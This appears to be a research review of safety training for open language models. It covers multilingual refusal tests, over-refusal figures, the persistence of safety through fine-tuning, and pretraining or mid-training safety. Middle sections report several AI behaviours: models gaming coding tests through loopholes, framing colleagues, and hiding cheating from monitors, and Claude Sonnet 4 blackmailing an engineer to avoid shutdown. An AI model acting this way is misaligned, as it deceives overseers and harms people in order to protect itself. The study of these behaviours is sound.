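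Models good enough to translate harmful requests often refuse to do so. The researchers avoided this problem by using templates. A model takes a harmful English request and replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled gaps, such as one for an illicit substance. The rest of the sentence is then harmless enough for the model to translate. It fills the gaps in the new language with harmful terms, with harmless ones to make a matching benign request, or with local references, such as a domestic extremist group.

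The training material started from 2,000 English requests, part of a set that grew to about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. For testing, the researchers expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 60 languages. Fluent speakers of 11 of the languages checked a sample and agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels but only 65 per cent of the harmless ones, so some apparent over-refusal on this test is probably justified.

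Results in English did not reliably predict results in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of the 200 original harmful requests but with 13.7 per cent of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0 per cent in English and 5.3 per cent in translation. gpt-oss-20b stayed below 1 per cent throughout, but it also refused 31.8 per cent of the matched harmless requests.

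On average, local references did not make requests more dangerous, and in most of the leading models they lowered the rate of harmful compliance. But they exposed different weaknesses. When the researchers changed only one term in otherwise identical requests, about 45 per cent of the failures that occurred with just one kind of term occurred with local terms.

The team then trained several models, first with SFT on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then with DPO on pairs of each model's own responses. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after SFT and after DPO. The first two columns of results are averages across the test languages.

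| Checkpoint | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, pretrained only | 14.2 → 3.3 → 1.5 | 1.6 → 13.5 → 7.7 | 49.9 → 45.2 → 46.9 |
| Apertus 8B, instruct | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, instruct | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruct | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
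| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Compliance with harmful requests ended at 3 per cent or less in every model. Starting the safety training from the pretrained checkpoint rather than the finished instruct model made almost no difference for Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model. DPO undid much of the over-refusal that SFT caused, though Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included, so a developer may not need examples in every language.

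Along with this improvement, the instruct models lost 7 to 16 points in school mathematics, which the researchers attribute partly to the quality of their general instruction data. The main results also lack a model trained on the same amount of English-only safety data, so some of the improvement may come simply from more safety training in any language. None of these checkpoints is a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in reasoning traces written in other languages.

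### Agent tasks and habits learned in RL

RL for programming agents usually rewards code that passes tests, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for instance by making the program exit with a success signal before the tests run. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned such tricks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, including by sabotaging work. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow fault.

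The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result in March 2026 with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. It gave them competitive programming problems with three loopholes in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the institute had trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. After RL, the institute averaged each model's misalignment rate over six tests.

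The models learned to cheat much more reliably than they became misaligned. With the loopholes in the prompt, all four learned to cheat in most settings, but the most misaligned runs averaged 4.0 to 6.4 per cent misalignment. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither gpt-oss model did. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo averaged 12.8 and 10.0 per cent misalignment in two runs, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo averaged 6.3 and 5.7 per cent.

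Most of that came from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo did so 65 per cent of the time in one run and 39 per cent in the other, although the runs differed only in their random seed. A control version of this model, trained with the loopholes closed, also became slightly more misaligned, so the effect of cheating is less certain than it appears from the raw scores. When the institute accidentally combined the two versions, all four models learned to cheat, but gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned.

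In some runs, the model attempted the problem honestly in its trace but cheated in the code it submitted. This was more common with a stronger KL penalty, though the institute compared too few runs to be sure. A plausible reason is that most of the tokens are in the trace, so the penalty mainly preserves the old style of reasoning while the much shorter answer changes.

The institute stopped at this point. It did not test whether a later round of safety training would remove the cheating or the misalignment.

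OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could reverse misalignment in its closed model GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made the model broadly malicious by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent, even though health is unrelated to code.

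They attribute this to the insecure code having strengthened internal features associated with toxic or sarcastic characters, which the model had learned in pretraining. Suppressing those features also reduced the misbehaviour. If bad data mainly makes the model act like a different character, a little good data could plausibly switch it back.

The reversal was incomplete, despite the headline figures. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so unrelated data stopped the fault from spreading but did not fully correct it. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to other kinds of misbehaviour. They reversed damage from SFT, whereas the cheating in the institute's experiment came from many steps of RL that rewarded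 it.

Another approach is to choose safety data that generalises to agent tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using only closed Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions when fictional scenarios gave it a motive, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this to a gap in its safety data, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use.

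The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the average rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, did at least as well without any such scenarios. The quality of that advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each response against Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

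The advice data also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test scenarios improved the test score but did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. In separate experiments, adding unused tools to ordinary chat prompts during safety RL made the model improve faster on the agent scenarios. Training a base model on documents about Claude's values, along with stories of AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This training comes before post-training, so it isn't a late addition.

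Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested that on an open model, gpt-oss-20b. They used synthetic documents, SFT and RL to teach it a short set of rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. The model learned the rules well enough to refuse harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, which the original sometimes answered. But on tests of harmful agent actions, two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse than the original, and the third did about the same.

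The researchers then used RL to reward breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to the harmful mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of the problems and the rule-trained models to 60 per cent. After 120 steps, the rates were nearly equal. In another experiment, which used programming tasks with loopholes, the rule-trained models also learned to cheat.

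The rules did affect the models' reasoning. When rule-trained models gave harmful answers, 92 per cent of the traces included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same RL. One such argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Monitors also caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating on programming tasks.

This does not directly replicate Anthropic's work. The model was small, and the rules included preferences for America and for certain cheeses, which the researchers added because they are easy to measure. Only one version gave a substantive reason for avoiding harm, which was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting its models. That is very different from careful advice about an ethical dilemma, and nobody has yet reported whether Anthropic's advice data would work on an open model.

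## Does safety added late last as long as safety added earlier?

Developers who publish a model's weights can't control what happens to its safety training. Some users will weaken it by accident when they fine-tune the model on harmless data, and others will remove it on purpose. Safety training done earlier, during pretraining or mid-training, might hold up better. The experiments that test this use small models, and most don't directly compare early and late safety training.

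### Harmless fine-tuning

A company might fine-tune an open model to summarise its customers' chats. This training can erase or mask the model's refusals, much as reasoning training does, even though nothing in the summaries encourages harm.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* measured how much safety survives further fine-tuning. The researchers could not vary the training of Meta's released Llama 2 7B chat model, so they built their own version from the pretrained model. They fine-tuned it on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with a varying number of harmful requests, each paired with the response Meta's chat model gave. They then fine-tuned this model on harmless data, either the Alpaca instructions or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chats with summaries. The table gives harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI. The researchers chose the sets of 1,000 and 5,000 examples at random.

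| Safety examples | Before further training (%) | After Alpaca (%) | After SAMSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| About 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

Safety training on 1,000 examples made the model much safer, but after further training on Alpaca it was as harmful as a model that had never had safety training. STAR-1 and DirectRefusal also contain about 1,000 examples, but they are used to train finished reasoning models, which the experiment did not include, so their effects might last for more or less time.

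*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a measure of how much safety survives. If S stands for safety training and H for the later training, then

persistence = [Safety(S, then H) − Safety(H alone)] / [Safety(S alone) − Safety(H alone)].

A persistence of 1 means that the later training did no damage, and 0 means that it completely undid the safety training. For the Llama model with the most safety data, persistence is 0.44 after Alpaca and 0.50 after SAMSum. With 1,000 safety examples, it is about zero after Alpaca and 0.21 after SAMSum. The larger, 13-billion-parameter version did no better. With the full safety data, its rate of harmful responses rose from 9.0 per cent to 38.0 per cent after Alpaca and 53.3 per cent after SAMSum.

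More encouragingly, the paper that defines persistence reports that its agents' safety training survived a second stage of training for helpfulness. Both this result and the Llama result can be right, because the second stage taught agents to complete tasks, whereas the Llama experiment used ordinary SFT on chat data.

The choice of safety examples had a smaller effect than their number. The researchers compared safety examples that resembled the later fine-tuning data with examples that did not, measuring similarity by a model's internal activations. With 5,000 examples, the dissimilar set left the 7-billion-parameter model 3 to 5 points safer after harmless fine-tuning than the similar set did. Five points is only 15 of HEx-PHI's 300 prompts, and *GradShield* (2026), a paper on safer fine-tuning, warns that small changes in evaluation can strongly affect measured safety. The developer of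 an open model also can't know what data its users will choose. A company that hosts fine-tuning could make more use of the result by comparing a customer's data with the safety data behind several models and picking the model whose safety data is least similar.

Adding safety examples equal to 3 per cent of the harmless fine-tuning data helped much more. For the model with the most earlier safety data, the harmful-response rate fell from 29.7 to 2.7 per cent after fine-tuning on SAMSum, and from 32.3 to 21.7 per cent after Alpaca. With the same additions, a model with no earlier safety training had rates of 17.7 and 31.7 per cent, so the earlier training still made a difference. This remedy needs little extra data, but it depends on users knowing about the problem and wanting to fix it.

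### Planning for deliberate removal

Anyone with the weights can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards at little cost. The University of Oxford (2025) described modified text models without safeguards as already widespread. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider what the model could do if it never refused.

OpenAI tried to answer this question for gpt-oss in its August 2025 paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to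 release it.

Late safety training doesn't affect such an estimate, which assumes that somebody has already undone it. The reassurance comes entirely from the model's limited ability, so it will shrink as open models improve. The estimate also depends on how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities. Someone with better training methods or tools could later get more out of the same weights.

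Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, did a similar worst-case study for Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also ran internal tests and had four outside organisations test Inkling, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable test for a single release, but the test becomes easier to pass each time somebody publishes a more dangerous model. Each release in a long series could pass by adding only a little risk, and the total increase could still be large.

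For riskier models, Thinking Machines Lab proposes to widen access in stages. It could begin with monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on its own servers, or access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. In November it released a 594-billion-parameter model this way, first offering it through its hosted service with closed weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said that the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week may be long enough to catch a serious fault in the model, but it gives people who defend computer systems little time to prepare.

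Thinking Machines Lab is also investigating whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. If a danger depends on specialised knowledge, a developer might leave that knowledge out of the pretraining data or reduce it during post-training. The company calls this an open research question.

There is some evidence for the first approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents filtering as a way to shape what a model can do during pretraining. The Oxford announcement describes a project that filtered biology-related text out of the training data to guard against biological threats. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training aimed at restoring the missing knowledge. This resistance is far more durable than any refusal behaviour discussed here. But filtering protects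 only against dangers that require rare knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter without such knowledge, so developers will still have to train models to refuse.

### Starting during pretraining

Developers can also teach refusals during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when the safety measures began. One model had them from the start. Two others were trained only on safe text until the measures began, one after 20 per cent of the tokens and the other after 60 per cent. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout and never had the other measures.

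The researchers changed harmful web pages instead of deleting them. They had a model rewrite the pages to keep useful facts and explain the danger, and turn the worst pages into harmful requests with refusals. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text, so that the model trained on that text learned to expect the marker when a passage was harmful.

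The researchers used this marker in a safer decoding method called SafeBeam, which keeps ten possible continuations in progress and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker. In ordinary decoding, they sampled each new token from the model's ten most likely choices.

All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, followed by one pass of SFT on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table shows which starting point gave the safest results at each stage. The last row covers jailbreaks that the researchers optimised against each model.

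| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language and facts. SafeBeam, by contrast, depends on a reliable association between the marker and harmful text, and starting earlier gives the model more time to learn it. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using the activations of models that started early, which supports this explanation. But SafeBeam resisted jailbreaks better with a later start, which doesn't fit the explanation neatly.

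SafeBeam is also easy to turn off in an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model chooses the decoding method. A user who wants harmful answers can go back to ordinary decoding.

Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding. Filtering can remove dangerous knowledge, but a model trained without text about harm may not recognise a harmful request. Starting the safety measures early did not obviously reduce capability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2 per cent when the measures started at 0 per cent of training and 35.6 per cent when they started at 60 per cent.

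The study can't fully separate timing from quantity. The model that started at 0 per cent trained on the altered data mix for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60 per cent trained on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data did not always make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Giving every model the same amount of safety data would be a better test.

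More importantly for this comparison, none of the four models learned from ordinary web text and got its safety only from post-training, so the study ranks early schedules but doesn't show how much better any of them is than late training. Other work supports an advantage for early training in general. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which later training had more trouble removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse. It suggests that mixing specialised data into general pretraining helps because no batch is mostly specialised material, which discourages memorisation.

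### Safety mid-training

Adding safety during mid-training is cheaper than adding it during pretraining. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tested this approach in *Safety Mid-Training* (October 2026), using pretrained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They collected about 185,000 prompts, of which 23 per cent were harmful and the rest covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.

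Before training the model, the researchers had it write two texts for each prompt. The first was a short reference document stating the task, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. For an attempt to steal someone's password, the document would describe the harm to privacy and suggest legitimate account recovery. The second was a reasoning trace with an answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, filtered both. The researchers used the same format for harmful and harmless prompts because they wanted the model to learn safety as part of its general reasoning.

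The final data came to about 200 million tokens, or 0.2 per cent of Olmo 3's mid-training mix. After Qwen3-4B was trained on it, the model's average harmful-response rate fell from 34.1 to 6.6 per cent. Its average score on general benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 73.1 per cent, probably in large part because the pretrained model had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected form.

Training without harmful prompts left the model unsafe. When trained only on harmful prompts, the model gave no harmful responses but refused many harmless requests. A mix with about a quarter harmful prompts gave the best balance.

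Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the training stage itself made a difference. They used the same reasoning traces for SFT in one copy of Qwen3-4B and for mid-training in another. The harmful-response rate was 22.8 per cent after SFT and 7.5 per cent after mid-training. The general score was also about 6 points higher after mid-training.

This is strong evidence that the training recipe matters, but weaker evidence about timing. Both copies started from the same pretrained model, so the data was introduced at the same stage, but the training method differed. Mid-training, unlike SFT, also computes the loss on the prompt. The SFT result also looks unusually poor. In another of the paper's experiments, SFT on only about 10,000 examples with the model's own traces, half of them about safety, reduced the rate to 10.8 per cent.

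### What survived later training

The researchers next trained some of the models with SFT on about 10,000 general examples with no safety prompts, and others with RL on 5,000 general prompts with no reward for safety.

In the RL experiment, Qwen3-4B without mid-training ended up 13.2 points less safe when its RL data left out safety than when half of the data concerned it. With mid-training, the difference was only 1.4 points. The 13.2-point gap measures the benefit of including safety data in RL, not the loss of earlier safety training, because the model without mid-training was a plain pretrained one that had no such training. To compare the durability of early and late safety, the experiment would have needed a third model that had safety SFT before the general RL.

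The SFT experiment has a similar gap, but it lets us compare what each stage contributes. The table shows harmful-response rates for models with safety data in neither stage, one stage or both. All of the models had SFT on traces they had generated themselves.

| Model | Neither (%) | SFT only (%) | Mid-training only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3 | 17.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
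| Qwen3-4B | 13.6 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.6 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The effects of early and late safety training seem to add up. Safety data in SFT lowered the rate by about 2 points in every mid-trained model, and the safest models had safety data in both stages. Each stage can also partly replace the other. In the smallest model, safety data in SFT lowered the rate by 9 points without mid-training but by only 2 with it.

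Mid-training did more than SFT at every size, but it included roughly 43,000 harmful prompts, while the SFT mix had about 5,000 safety examples. A late stage with 43,000 might have done better, especially since the amount of safety data had a large effect on Llama 2.

The general SFT was also gentler than what many users would do. Its traces followed the same format as the mid-training data, including attention to consequences, and each model wrote its own. ThinkSafe's results suggest that a model's own responses tend to change it less than another model's do. Averaged over the different SFT mixes, the mid-trained Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses 9.4 per cent of the time after SFT on traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 5.9 per cent after SFT on its own. Without mid-training, Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses 26.2 per cent of the time after SFT on Claude's traces, so most of the benefit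 of mid-training remained.

Safety added early did not always last. Zhao and colleagues also tried early safety data from two previous projects, Safety Pretraining and Alignment Pretraining. When the later SFT mix included safety examples, the resulting Qwen3-8B models had harmful-response rates of 5.0 and 4.6 per cent. With general SFT alone, the rates were 15.9 and 18.0 per cent, worse than the 11.6 per cent of the model with no early safety data. The SFT for these models used traces written by a different model, which may account for some of the damage. Still, the content and format of early safety data seem to matter at least as much as when it is added.

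It may even be possible to add durable safety late. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) started with SafeLM-1.7B, a model that had learned safety in pretraining, and distilled its behaviour into SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. It used the same kind of distillation that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the distilled SmolLM2 stayed safer than a copy with only the usual safety post-training. It also kept much more general ability than SafeLM had.

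If this works for larger models, developers could copy the benefit of safety pretraining into models they already have, once one developer has paid to train a suitable teacher. All the models compared had the same safety post-training before the test, so the distillation supplemented ordinary late training rather than replacing it.

### Why developers still add safety late

Adding safety late has practical advantages regardless of how long the safety lasts. It is cheap. Scale AI's run on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt cost $186. Mid-training on 200 million tokens is cheap too, and Zhao and colleagues did all their experiments on a workstation with four GPUs. But a developer who changes a model at mid-training has to repeat all the post-training that follows, which for a large reasoning model costs more than the mid-training itself.

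Safety added late is easier to revise. Suppose a bank's model is allowed to explain a new kind of investment, and then the law changes so that only a licensed adviser can. The bank can write new examples and run a short training stage within days. If it had taught the old rule throughout pretraining, the durability that protects good behaviour could make the outdated behaviour harder to remove.

An organisation that has only the final weights, such as a hospital using a downloaded model, can only add safety late. It can deal with erosion by doing safety training last. Shanghai AI Laboratory did this for the same reason when it trained SafeWork-R1, putting safety after the hardest capability training. In the experiments on agents, training for helpfulness first and safety second gave results much like those of safety training alone. A user who fine-tunes a model every few months could repeat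 the safety stage each time, so late safety doesn't have to last long for well-meaning users who know when to renew it. Repeating the training doesn't help against people who want the safeguards gone.

### What the small models leave untested

The timing experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The later training was also brief, consisting of one pass over GSM8K, about 10,000 SFT examples or 5,000 RL prompts. Ai2 used more than 2 million prompts in the SFT stage alone when it turned Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model. Safety might not survive training on that scale even if it survives a few thousand harmless examples.

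The studies by Sam and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues also used only harmless data for the later training, so their results are weak evidence about whether early refusals would survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. The filtering experiments did test resistance to deliberate retraining, but the models in them lacked knowledge, which is harder to restore than a willingness to answer.

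A fully open model such as Olmo 3 32B would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could add the same safety examples to one copy during mid-training and to another at the end of training, adjusting the training until both copies had the same harmful-response rate. They would then fine-tune both on the same harmless data and see which became unsafe first.
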